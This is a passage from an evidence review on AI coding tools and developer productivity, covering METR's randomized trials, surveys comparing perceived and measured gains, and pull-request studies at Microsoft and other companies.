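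All this could explain why AI didn't speed the developers up, but not why it slowed them down, since they were free to ignore it. They must have kept using it on tasks where it made them slower. Most likely they didn't notice, because they believed, both before and after the trial, that AI was making them faster. Some may also have preferred to work more slowly with less effort. A few said AI made the work easier, others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended.

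### Objections to the trial

The trial gives little reason to blame the whole slowdown on inexperience with the tools. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although 93% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, and METR gave them basic training. But those who had used Cursor slowed down about as much as the others, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks changed little. One developer with over 50 hours of Cursor experience did appear to be faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer told the researchers that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours, and AI had slowed that person down. Counting both, the gain for experienced users falls from about 25% to roughly zero, though two people are too few to settle whether long practice helps.

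Measurement error is even less likely to explain the slowdown. Developers reported their own times, but where the researchers could compare these reports with screen recordings, the two measures gave slowdowns of 24% and 25%. About 12% of tasks had not passed review when the trial ended, so the researchers had to fill in the missing review time. Extreme assumptions in either direction moved the slowdown only to 14% or 23%. Developers who finished every task they had committed to had a slowdown of 21%. In the recordings, developers used AI on 3 of 54 tasks where it was forbidden and didn't use it on about a sixth of the tasks where it was allowed, but both would tend to shrink the measured difference.

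Developers may also have done more work on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time on AI-allowed tasks, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). The comparison would be unfair to AI if the extra lines were useful tests rather than padding. However, developers who reported expanding their tasks had a smaller slowdown than those who didn't, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown. This evidence relies on developers' memories of their own habits, so it weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

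A few problems have no good answer. Developers chose the order of their tasks after the coin flips, and might have done the ones without AI when they had more energy. Several said that being in an experiment had led them to use AI when they normally wouldn't. There were also only 16 developers, and the interval became somewhat wider when the researchers allowed for the chance that the group was unusual. Its lower end was already only a 2% slowdown. So it is safer to conclude that AI didn't speed these developers up by much than that it slowed them down. A saving of 20%, about what the trial at Google suggested, is far outside the interval.

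These findings don't automatically apply to other developers, as Becker and colleagues explain at length. Their result is compatible with large time savings on new projects or in unfamiliar code. Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025, when agents could often write the core of a fix for these projects but left out documentation or tests that the maintainers required. The models of late 2026 can complete far longer tasks, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to how they affect the same developers' speed.

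### The follow-up and its missing participants

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to find out how much had changed. It included 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some newer and smaller than those in the first trial. METR kept the same design but paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, METR, 2026) estimated that tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR reported the figures mainly to explain why it didn't trust them.

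The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. A growing share of those METR approached refused to do half their tasks that way, even though METR would pay them for work they chose themselves. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If the developers who refuse are the ones AI helps most, the experiment will underestimate the average saving. This is uncertain, because the developers in the 2025 trial had also expected AI to help them and were wrong. Still, it would be surprising if developers' expectations were unrelated to their real gains, so this bias probably makes the estimates too low.

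Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part also told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting any issue that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Leaving out the tasks with the largest expected savings also lowers the estimate.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of their no-AI tasks. If developers give up on the long tasks and finish the short ones, the average time without AI comes out too short, and AI's advantage looks smaller than it is.

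The lower pay probably made the other problems worse, because fewer people will agree to work without AI for $50 an hour than for $150, though it doesn't by itself bias the estimate in either direction. It also complicates any comparison with the first trial, since part of the difference between 19% more time and 18% less could come from which developers agreed to return at a third of the rate.

Time spent on a task is harder to measure when developers run several agents at once. A developer might start an agent on one issue and work on something else until it finishes. Reporting the whole period as time spent on the first issue makes AI look slower than it was, while reporting only the minutes spent typing the request and reading the result may make it look too fast, because switching between problems also takes time. METR found that developers had difficulty reporting this time accurately,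 and the error could be in either direction.

Differences in quality could also bias the result. Some developers said their finished work differed between tasks with and without AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote. The experiment would understate AI's benefit if developers wrote more tests with AI, and overstate it if they wrote worse code.

METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the true savings, and that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. That seems right, although the data are weak evidence for it and much of the support comes from conversations with participants. METR also says the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits how far off the averages can be.

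In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to estimate how far off METR's estimates might be, and found an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved 25%. The 12% figure gives some support to METR's reasoning, because it suggests that developers can partly predict which tasks AI will speed up, and that the tasks they held back would therefore have raised the average.

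This is only weak support, however. TFD didn't calculate intervals and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger contrast. Also, only a task that would take more than an hour by hand can save an hour, so the 12% might reflect longer tasks rather than better forecasts.

TFD then makes a deliberately generous adjustment, assuming that half the tasks and half the developers are missing, that the missing tasks resemble those with the larger savings, and that the missing developers gain as much as the most successful one in the data. This raises the overall saving to about 20%, or 1.25 times the speed. If AI was doubling developers' speed at the time, the missing people and tasks must have been unlike almost anything in the experiment. The developer who avoided the 20-hour tasks describes such tasks, with a tenfold difference, but nobody measured them.

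### The trials on one scale

Converting each result to a speed ratio makes the uncertainty easier to see. A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference.

| Trial | Participants | Time with AI | Speed ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | 95 freelancers | 55.8% less | 2.26 | 1.27 to 9.1 |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | 96 Google engineers | 21% less | 1.27 | 0.97 to 1.67 |
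| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers | 19% more | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| METR, from August 2025, returning | 10 open-source developers | 18% less | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| METR, from August 2025, new | 47 open-source developers | 4% less | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

AI tools improved throughout this period, so the ratio column doesn't show that they got worse until 2025 and then recovered. Across the first three rows, it was mostly the work that changed, from a standard exercise, to an unfamiliar task in a familiar company, to issues in projects that the participants had spent years on, and AI had less to add each time.

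The rows for METR's original developers and for the ten who returned come closest to a fair comparison over time. Both groups worked under nearly the same rules, and the estimate rose from 0.84 to 1.22. Better tools are the obvious explanation, and the known biases probably hid some of the improvement. But the intervals overlap slightly, and the six who didn't return may have differed from the ten who did.

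### An agent against a copilot

The trials so far compare AI with no AI, but most developers in 2026 are choosing how much of the work to hand over. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, tested this in April and May 2025 with 20 students who used GitHub Copilot every week and had never used a coding agent. Each student did one task with Copilot's autocomplete and chat and a similar one with OpenHands, an open-source agent, in random order and with 40 minutes for each. The tasks were to fix a bug or add a feature in a large Python project, or to collect data from the web and analyse it. The researchers deliberately picked problems that agents had failed to solve alone.

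Participants solved 5 of 20 tasks (25%) with Copilot and 12 of 20 (60%) with the agent. For correct solutions, they spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent, which would make them twice as fast. Some of that saving came from the agent installing the right versions of a project's dependencies without being asked. Participants using Copilot often struggled with this step, which took one of them about eight minutes.

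But the 12.5 minutes exclude the time participants spent waiting for the agent. With that included, the average was 27.9 minutes, slightly longer than with Copilot. Which figure matters depends on what the developer does while waiting. A developer who reviews a colleague's pull request in that time gets most of the benefit, minus the effort of switching between tasks, but one who just watches the screen gets none of it. Participants in this study had nothing else to do while they waited.

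The times are also hard to compare. They come from only a few people, and nobody solved either of the data-analysis tasks with Copilot, so only the agent's average includes that kind of task. The difference in how many tasks people solved is more convincing (p = 0.02). It also matters because a percentage of time saved doesn't capture the gain when a developer can solve a problem with one tool but not with another. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, which develops OpenHands.

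### When nobody will work without AI

Chen and colleagues didn't need anyone to give up AI, and after its follow-up, METR had good reason to want the same advantage. In February 2026 it listed several ways to continue. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, so that people would follow the rules. It could assign AI by developer instead of by task, which would remove the temptation to hold back particular tasks. But half the participants would then have to give up AI completely, so even fewer people would join, and the results would be less precise. Or it could give everyone the same task, as the early trials had done.

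METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active human time to make a script run as fast as possible. The script fine-tuned a model, meaning it gave an existing AI model further training. Participants were randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and no group worked without AI. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast, or took about 45% less time.

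This design avoids many of the problems in the follow-up. Participants don't choose their tasks, so they can't hold any back, and enthusiastic users of AI have little reason to decline to take part. Counting only active human time also avoids some of the confusion about what to report while an agent is running. However, the result comes from a single task, which has an unusually clear measure of success.

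The 1.8 also compares two AI models, so it does not directly measure the difference between using AI and working by hand. Medical researchers accept a similar limit when they test a new drug against the best existing treatment because withholding treatment would be wrong. They learn which of the two is better, but they can tell how much better it is than no treatment only if earlier trials tested the old drug against a placebo.

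No earlier trial has compared Opus 4.6 with working by hand on this task. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast as working by hand, then Fable 5 made them 1.2 × 1.8 = 2.2 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 tripled their speed, the figure for Fable 5 is 5.4. A ratio from METR's earlier trials wouldn't help, because those developers were using older tools to fix issues in their own projects. Measuring the speedup from Opus 4.6 would require people to spend eight hours on the same script without any AI, and METR was already struggling to recruit such participants in 2025.

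## The gap between felt and measured gains

Surveys don't require developers to work without AI, so they avoid the recruitment problem that weakened METR's follow-up trial. But they rely on developers knowing how much AI helps them. METR's 2025 trial is the best test of whether developers know this, because the researchers asked them about the same tasks that were being timed.

The developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%, but Becker and colleagues measured a 19% increase.

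Experts were even further off. METR described the trial to 34 specialists in economics and 54 in machine learning, and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate prediction. The economists predicted a time saving of 39% and the machine learning group 38%.

The developers still seem to have known which tasks suited AI better, even though they were wrong about whether it saved time overall. AI slowed them down least on the tasks where they had expected it to save the most time, and it didn't slow them down at all where they had expected it to cut the time by at least a third. So it is probably safer to ask developers where AI helps than to ask how much it helps.

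### Why developers might misjudge

The developers' time logs agreed with their screen recordings, so they knew roughly how long each task had taken. They misjudged how much AI had changed those times. In the exit survey, they gave one number for the whole trial, where 2 meant AI had made them twice as fast and 0.5 meant half as fast. But each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. They had also done many tasks without AI, but those tasks differed in content and length, which is hard to adjust for from memory.

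The developers may also have forgotten the time they spent waiting for the AI, but that was only about 4% of their working time when AI was allowed. Forgetting all of it would still leave a slowdown of 14% (1.19 × 0.96 = 1.14). Also forgetting the 9% they spent checking and cleaning up the AI's output would reduce the slowdown to about 4%. To remember a 20% saving, they would have had to forget about a third of their working time.

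Effort is a more promising explanation. One developer in the trial "didn't really think about some of the problems" when using AI, and an hour of easy work may seem shorter than an hour of hard work. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,237 American adults' sense of time on 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medalists or summarising an article. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them, either alone or with a chatbot. The predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but tasks done with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. AI didn't save a significant amount of time overall, yet the people who used it rated the work as less effortful.

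*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), by the same team, reports three more experiments with 2,691 people in total. In one, participants expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. They spent more than half of their AI-assisted time writing the request. In another, a little experience with AI made the misjudgement worse. People who had to use AI on their first two tasks were afterwards more convinced that it was faster, and chose it more often for later tasks, than people who had started without it.

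These tasks all took less than five minutes, so typing a request used up much of whatever time AI could save. That isn't true of a bug that takes a morning to find. The experiments make it more plausible that developers mistake ease for speed, but we can't use them to estimate the size of that error.

Developers may also judge their productivity by how well the tool seems to work. According to *AIDev* (2026), Ziegler and colleagues found that the share of suggestions developers accept is a better predictor of how productive they feel than rough measures of their output are.

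### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. Of these, 87 were software engineers, and most of the rest were researchers, academics, students, founders or managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked three questions about the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI. For example, it asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

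Respondents thought the gain was growing. Their median estimate of the increase in value was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. We should be cautious about the later figures, because at the time the 2025 figure refers to, the developers in METR's trial also believed that AI was helping them and were wrong. But the respondents were different people from the developers in the trial, and they were estimating value rather than time.

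METR considers averages this high possible but has several reasons to doubt them. Its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have corrected their answers because they knew about the 2025 trial, but they may also have overcorrected or do work that AI helps with less. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only one of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR suspected that even this person's gain was more in quantity than in value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have unusual views about AI.

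Another survey, by the software company Atlassian, found the opposite trend. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The tools didn't get worse in that year. Atlassian may have surveyed different developers, or developers may have grown so used to AI that they now compare it with last year's AI instead of with working by hand.

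### Why speed and value differ

The threefold gain in speed and the smaller gain in value could both be accurate. Suppose a developer on the bill-splitting app uses AI to build ten dashboards that show how people tip. Each would have taken four hours by hand, so the developer can truthfully claim to have done 40 hours of work. But the developer would have built each one by hand only if it took an hour or less, so the ten dashboards together are worth only ten hours of work.

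If each dashboard took half an hour with AI, the developer spent five hours on all ten. That is eight times as fast as building them by hand (40 ÷ 5), but the dashboards are worth only twice as much as five hours of ordinary work (10 ÷ 5). If each had taken an hour and a half, the developer would still have been 2.7 times as fast, but would have spent 15 hours on dashboards worth ten hours of ordinary work.

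METR (2026) calls this sort of job a "Cadillac task": people do it only because AI has made it cheap, and it is worth much less than it would once have cost. METR distinguishes three measures of AI's effect:

- The gain on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work people did before they had it.
- The gain on new tasks is how much faster AI makes the work they choose now that they have it.
- The gain in value is how much more their work is worth.

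Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the gain on old tasks and the gain on new tasks. The gain on old tasks is too low because it ignores the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster, while the gain on new tasks is too high because it counts the time that work would have taken by hand, which nobody would have spent.

In METR's example, an engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI doubles the speed of pull requests but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each, and so finishes four documents and eight pull requests instead of four of each. The original day's tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 1.33 times. The new day's tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 1.5 times. If the value of a day's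 work is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from 4 to 5.66, a gain of 1.41 times.

The measures move apart as AI gets faster. METR's other example starts with pull requests that take five hours and cuts them to one.

| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Gain in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Gain on new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

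A companion note by METR gives the general rule. Suppose the time for one kind of task falls from *t*₀ to *t*₁ hours, and the number a person chooses to do rises from *x*₀ to *x*₁. Then

(*t*₀ − *t*₁) × *x*₀ ≤ gain in value ≤ (*t*₀ − *t*₁) × *x*₁

For the dashboards, *t*₀ is 4, *t*₁ is 0.5, *x*₀ is 0 and *x*₁ is 10, so the gain is between 0 and 35 hours. The true gain is 5 hours, because the dashboards were worth 10 hours and took 5. The range is this wide because the developer built no dashboards before AI, so the old tasks contain no information about them.

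The rule assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and choose their work accordingly. METR's trial suggests that they often don't know this, and METR warns that the order of the three measures can then reverse. A developer who wrongly believes that AI speeds up some kind of task will do more of it and get less value from the day.

Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to its own estimates. It used language models to estimate how long AI-assisted work would have taken an engineer without AI. It treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

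A small amount of work that AI greatly speeds up is enough to produce a very large figure for overall speed. If someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI makes no difference to the rest of their work, their speed for the whole week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times normal. METR was surprised that its respondents' answers about speed and value weren't further apart.

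### Opinions and measurements in other studies

*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also compared developers' opinions with logs of their activity in JetBrains code editors. The logs covered two years, ending in October 2024, and came from 400 developers who had come to use the company's AI assistant regularly and 400 who never used it. The opinions came from a separate survey of 62 developers who used AI tools.

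In the survey, 82.3% of respondents said AI had increased their productivity, while about half had noticed no change in how often they edited their code or switched between tasks. In the logs, the number of characters AI users typed per month grew by an average of 587 each month, compared with 75 for the others. The number they deleted grew by 102 a month, compared with 7.6. AI users also switched back to the editor from other windows more and more often, while the other group did so less.

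The logs and the survey cover different people, and 43.5% of those surveyed said they edited more, so the two sources don't establish that developers fail to notice how AI changes their work. Developers who adopted AI may also have been getting busier anyway. Sergeyuk and colleagues treat the two sources as complementary, which seems right. Typing more while deleting more is weak evidence that productivity rose or fell.

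Wittig and colleagues reviewed many more studies. They classified 167 results from papers explicitly about productivity and found that 71.1% of those based on people's perceptions were positive, compared with 54.5% of those based on objective measures. The difference was larger between results reported only as a general tendency (81.5% positive) and those tested statistically (53.9% positive).

Wittig and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, partly because several results often came from the same paper. Some of the difference may also come from questionnaires that give people no clear way to say AI made them less productive. The tested results were still positive far more often (53.9%) than negative (13.2%), and most of the rest were neutral. The pattern is a reason to discount enthusiastic surveys, but not to conclude that the gains disappear when measured.

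In *Vibe Coding* (2026), another review, the effects span about 70 percentage points, with self-reported and vendor-reported gains at the top and independently measured effects at the bottom. Much of that spread may come from comparing different quantities, as the review notes. METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that compared survey and experimental results for the same people using the same measure. That trial had only 16 developers using early-2025 tools, which is too little evidence to justify subtracting 40 points from every survey estimate.

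### Gains that measurements miss

Self-reports can also capture benefits that a timed trial or a count of pull requests would miss. Suppose the bill-splitting app runs only on Android, and a developer who has never written an iPhone app uses AI to make an iPhone version. The developer would never have attempted this alone, so there is no earlier time to compare it with. A count would show only a few more pull requests, but the developer can report that the iPhone version exists because of AI.

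Similarly, one developer in METR's 2025 trial described using AI to make tedious improvements that might not have seemed worth the trouble without it. The trial counted the extra minutes but not the value of the improvements. In the follow-up, some developers told METR they now chose different tasks to suit agents' strengths, so differences in time might not reflect differences in value.

People can also recognise when counting output overstates the gains. Ten new dashboards look like a lot, but only someone who knows the project can tell that they were worth just ten hours. That person doesn't have to be the developer who built them. METR recommends that AI companies survey managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased about the gains.

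Reduced effort is a benefit even when it saves no time, but researchers mostly have to measure it by asking people. Only three papers in the review by Wittig and colleagues measured well-being, all through self-reports of symptoms such as stress and fatigue.

METR tried to measure how much people value AI by asking what they would give up to keep it for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because an employee's extra output mostly benefits the employer. For a future survey, it suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month to give them a reason to answer carefully.

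## Output per developer in company and open-source data

Software companies already keep records of the code their developers submit, so researchers can study output without asking developers to time their work or estimate how much AI helps. They usually measure throughput, most often as pull requests per developer, which can reveal gains that timing a single task would not. For example, a developer who runs three agents at once may not fix any one bug sooner, but will probably merge more fixes in a week.

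### What a pull request count leaves out

A merged pull request is a sensible unit of work because it normally means that a reviewer has judged the change good enough for the main code. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* that the usual size of a pull request also stays fairly stable within an organisation. It varies a lot between organisations, though. In their data, developers at Microsoft completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week, and developers at the consulting firm Accenture completed 0.13. Accenture's developers submit far fewer because their pull requests change clients' live software and have to pass several rounds of checks. Raw counts are therefore a poor way to compare productivity between companies, so researchers look at percentage changes within a company.

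Even within one company, the number of pull requests can rise when the amount of work doesn't. A developer could split one change into several pull requests or pick easier work, since fixing a typo on the help page counts as much as adding a new payment method. Developers have a reason to do both on purpose if managers set a target, as one company did when it ordered its developers to double their output.

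A count per author also leaves out the time other people spend reviewing that author's work. A newcomer's extra pull request adds to the newcomer's count even if it takes an experienced developer an afternoon to review. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) compared the core contributors to open-source projects with everyone else before and after Copilot's launch. After the launch, the core contributors reviewed more pull requests, across more projects, and made fewer commits of their own. The paper reports a relative drop in commits of 42.9%, but its coefficient of 0.357 implies a drop of about 30% (1 − exp(−0.357) = 0.30).

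Weekly pull request counts are also very noisy, so even a trial with thousands of developers can give an imprecise estimate. Developers completed at least one pull request in only 37% of weeks at Microsoft and 13% at Accenture. The highest weekly count for a Microsoft developer was 892, which can't have been ordinary work.

### Three companies that randomized access

Cui and colleagues analysed trials that three companies ran in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot was mainly an autocomplete tool. In September 2022, Microsoft offered it to a random half of 1,746 developers. Accenture offered it to 61% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia from July 2023, with a training session and encouragement from managers. An unnamed electronics manufacturer invited all 3,054 participating developers in autumn 2023, in random order, so some teams got access six weeks before others. After the researchers excluded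 some developers, such as those who had left or changed organisation, 4,867 remained.

Many developers with access to Copilot didn't use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. Microsoft then ended the trial early, in April, because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot too. As a result, Copilot use differed substantially between the two groups for only a couple of months.

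Comparing those who signed up with those who didn't would bring back selection bias. Instead, the researchers compared everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, and scaled up the difference:

effect on users = effect of the offer ÷ difference in the share using Copilot

Before the control group got access to Copilot, the offer of it raised pull requests at Microsoft by 3.91%. The offer raised the share of developers using Copilot by an average of 17.6 percentage points over that period, so the estimated effect on users was 3.91 ÷ 0.176 = 22%. Dividing by 0.176 also increased the error, from 3.8 percentage points to 22. For their main estimates, Cui and colleagues reduced the error by including later months and giving more weight to the weeks when the two groups' use of Copilot differed most.

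| Company | Change in completed pull requests | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27.4% | 12.9 | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | 17.9% | 18.7 | −19% to 55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 54.0% | 42.6 | −30% to 138% |
| Combined | 26.08% | 10.3 | 6% to 46% |

The 95% confidence interval for the combined estimate is 26.08 ± 1.96 × 10.3, or about 6% to 46%. If researchers could repeat the trials many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. A manager would struggle to notice a 6% gain, while a 46% gain would be like adding nearly one developer for every two on the team. The trials are good evidence that autocomplete increased the number of pull requests, but they leave the size of the increase very uncertain.

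The total of 4,867 developers also makes the result sound broader than it is. The combined figure weights each company's estimate by one over its squared standard error, so Microsoft gets about 64% of the weight with under a third of the developers, while the manufacturer gets 6% of the weight with over 60% of them.

Accenture had started another trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who stayed, developers with Copilot made an estimated 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Microsoft hadn't recorded which members of the control group used Copilot in the first months, so Cui and colleagues left the abandoned trial out of their main result. Including it lowers the combined gain to 21%, with an interval from 2% to 41%.

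For a manager who buys licences and leaves their use optional, the effect of offering the tool matters more than the effect of using it. At Microsoft and Accenture combined, developers who were offered it had 4.7% more pull requests, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. But far more developers use these tools now than in early 2023, so Cui and colleagues suggest that the effect of using the tool may be the better guide for later rollouts.

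The companies ran the trials for their own business reasons, in collaboration with Microsoft, GitHub's owner. Two of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, and the team registered the study only after the trials had taken place.

Cui and colleagues also ran a difference-in-differences analysis of the same developers, which doesn't rely only on who randomly got the offer. It estimated gains of 7.6% at Microsoft (versus 27.4% in the randomized trial), 52.7% at Accenture (versus 17.9%), and 1.7% at the manufacturer (versus 54.0%). Some of this disagreement must be chance, because the trial estimates are so noisy. But the non-random estimate for Accenture had a standard error of only 9.5 points, so on its own it would have looked like solid evidence of a very large gain. A small standard error doesn't rule out selection bias, and the larger studies of newer tools have no random assignment.

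### Command-line agents at Microsoft

In early 2026 many Microsoft engineers began using two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January and had merged at least two pull requests in the previous four weeks.

Without a randomly chosen control group, the researchers had to construct a comparison. They took a sample of engineers who never used either tool, divided them at random into ten groups and calculated each group's average output per day. They then fitted a model to 461 days of data from before the rollout to find out how the adopters' output had moved with that of the ten groups. In simplified form, the model was

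adopters' output on day *t* = trend + *w*₁*G*₁ + *w*₂*G*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*G*₁₀

where each *G* is one group's output that day and each *w* is a weight. For the 115 days after the rollout, the model used the ten groups' actual output to predict what the adopters would have done without the agents. If a holiday reduced everyone's output, the prediction fell as well.

The adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a placebo test, the researchers repeated the analysis with a fake rollout date of 6 October 2025 and found a change of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%. So the method doesn't seem to produce false gains, and the adopters' output wasn't already far above the prediction that autumn. But the placebo test can't rule out another cause that began in January. Engineers who were about to start building a new product may have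 been the most eager to try an agent that week, and their output would have risen anyway.

The 24% is also an estimate of what command-line tools added to existing AI tools, not of the effect of AI compared with no AI. Microsoft's engineers had used Copilot in their code editors for several years, for autocomplete, chat and eventually agents, and could keep using it whether or not they adopted a command-line tool. The estimate applies to active engineers who were quick to try the new tools. Later and less enthusiastic adopters might gain less.

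The gain lasted through the four months of the study. It was 29.4% in February (interval 17.7% to 44.4%) and 20.0% in March and April (7.4% to 35.9%). Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude that it didn't fade, unlike an early gain among open-source users of Cursor that disappeared within a few months. The safer conclusion is that the gain hadn't disappeared, because the intervals are wide enough to allow a substantial decline.

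### Heavy weeks and light weeks

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's output across weeks. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50.1% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. The main risk, as in other within-person comparisons, is that engineers may use agents more in weeks when they would have merged more pull requests anyway.

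A developer on the bill-splitting app might spend one week in planning meetings, never open the agent, and merge one pull request. The next week, the same developer might code with the agent on all five days and merge three. Much of that increase would probably have happened without the agent, because the developer had more time to code. The researchers point out that weeks of heavy agent use may also contain easier tasks, and they treat the pattern as an association rather than proof of cause.

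The same problem affects their comparison of the two tools. Engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in weeks without either tool, compared with 11.4% more for Claude Code. The engineers may have used the tools for different kinds of tasks, or GitHub may have adapted Copilot CLI to how its parent company, Microsoft, works. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and encourages its staff to use them. The researchers disclose this and accept that it may have shaped the study. Their finding that Microsoft's product did better than a competitor's especially needs an outside check.

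Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, dealt with the meeting-week problem by taking account of how long people worked. They had 43 weeks of data from 2025 on 16,223 Microsoft engineers, including the hours each engineer actively spent in code editors and web browsers. Their model was

log(expected pull requests) = engineer + week + 0.021 × coding hours + 0.031 × browser hours + Copilot use

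The first two terms account for each engineer's usual output and for anything that affected the whole organisation in a given week. The last term depends on how many times that week Copilot showed a suggestion or the engineer accepted one or sent a prompt.

| Interactions with Copilot in the week | Pull requests compared with a week of no use |
|---|---|
| 1 to 41 | 21.0% more |
| 42 to 164 | 39.4% more |
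| 165 or more | 40.5% more |

Heilman and colleagues consider these estimates conservative because they hold coding time constant and so leave out any hours that Copilot saves. This is doubtful, because if Copilot lets an engineer finish six hours of coding in four, the estimate already includes the higher output per hour. If the engineer then spends the other two hours in meetings, total output rises by less than the estimate.

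Several checks make other explanations less likely. Engineers' pull requests had almost no relationship with their use of Microsoft's AI assistant in programs such as Word and Teams. The two should have risen together if engineers were just more energetic or keener on AI in some weeks. An engineer's Copilot use was associated with a rise of only 1% to 2% in their teammates' output, and the rise should have been larger if team deadlines explained the results. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks when they used Copilot heavily, so they weren't writing code instead of reviewing it.

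The researchers also checked whether pull requests had become smaller or easier. The gain in the heaviest weeks was larger for pull requests that changed seven or more files (70%), the opposite of what we would expect if engineers were splitting their work into smaller pieces. It was also larger (58%) when the researchers excluded changes that touched only documentation or configuration files.

None of this fully separates the effect of Copilot from the effect of doing the kind of work in which people use it. Copilot offers suggestions as an engineer types. In the same 20 coding hours, an engineer who reads code to track down one stubborn bug will see few suggestions and submit one pull request, while one who builds simple features will see hundreds and may submit five. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that easier tasks or bursts of motivation could still explain part of the result, and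 that only an experiment could settle the question. They consider one infeasible because taking Copilot away from people who rely on it would disrupt their work and measure the harm from losing the tool rather than the benefit of having it.

The estimate could also be too low, because engineers may have used a different AI tool in some of the weeks counted as no use. The 40.5% figure is therefore good evidence that Copilot use and output rise together for reasons other than long hours, but weak evidence of how much output would fall without Copilot.

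### Companies that switched to Cursor's agent

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied Cursor's agent using data from about 1,000 organisations. According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), companies that used the agent by default merged 39% more pull requests than companies that didn't. The rate at which developers later undid changes did not rise significantly.

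The 39% comes from comparing 24 organisations with only eight others, although the full data cover tens of thousands of developers. One or two unusual companies among the eight could change the figure considerably. Companies also aren't assigned to Cursor at random, and one that makes an agent its default may also be growing or reorganising.

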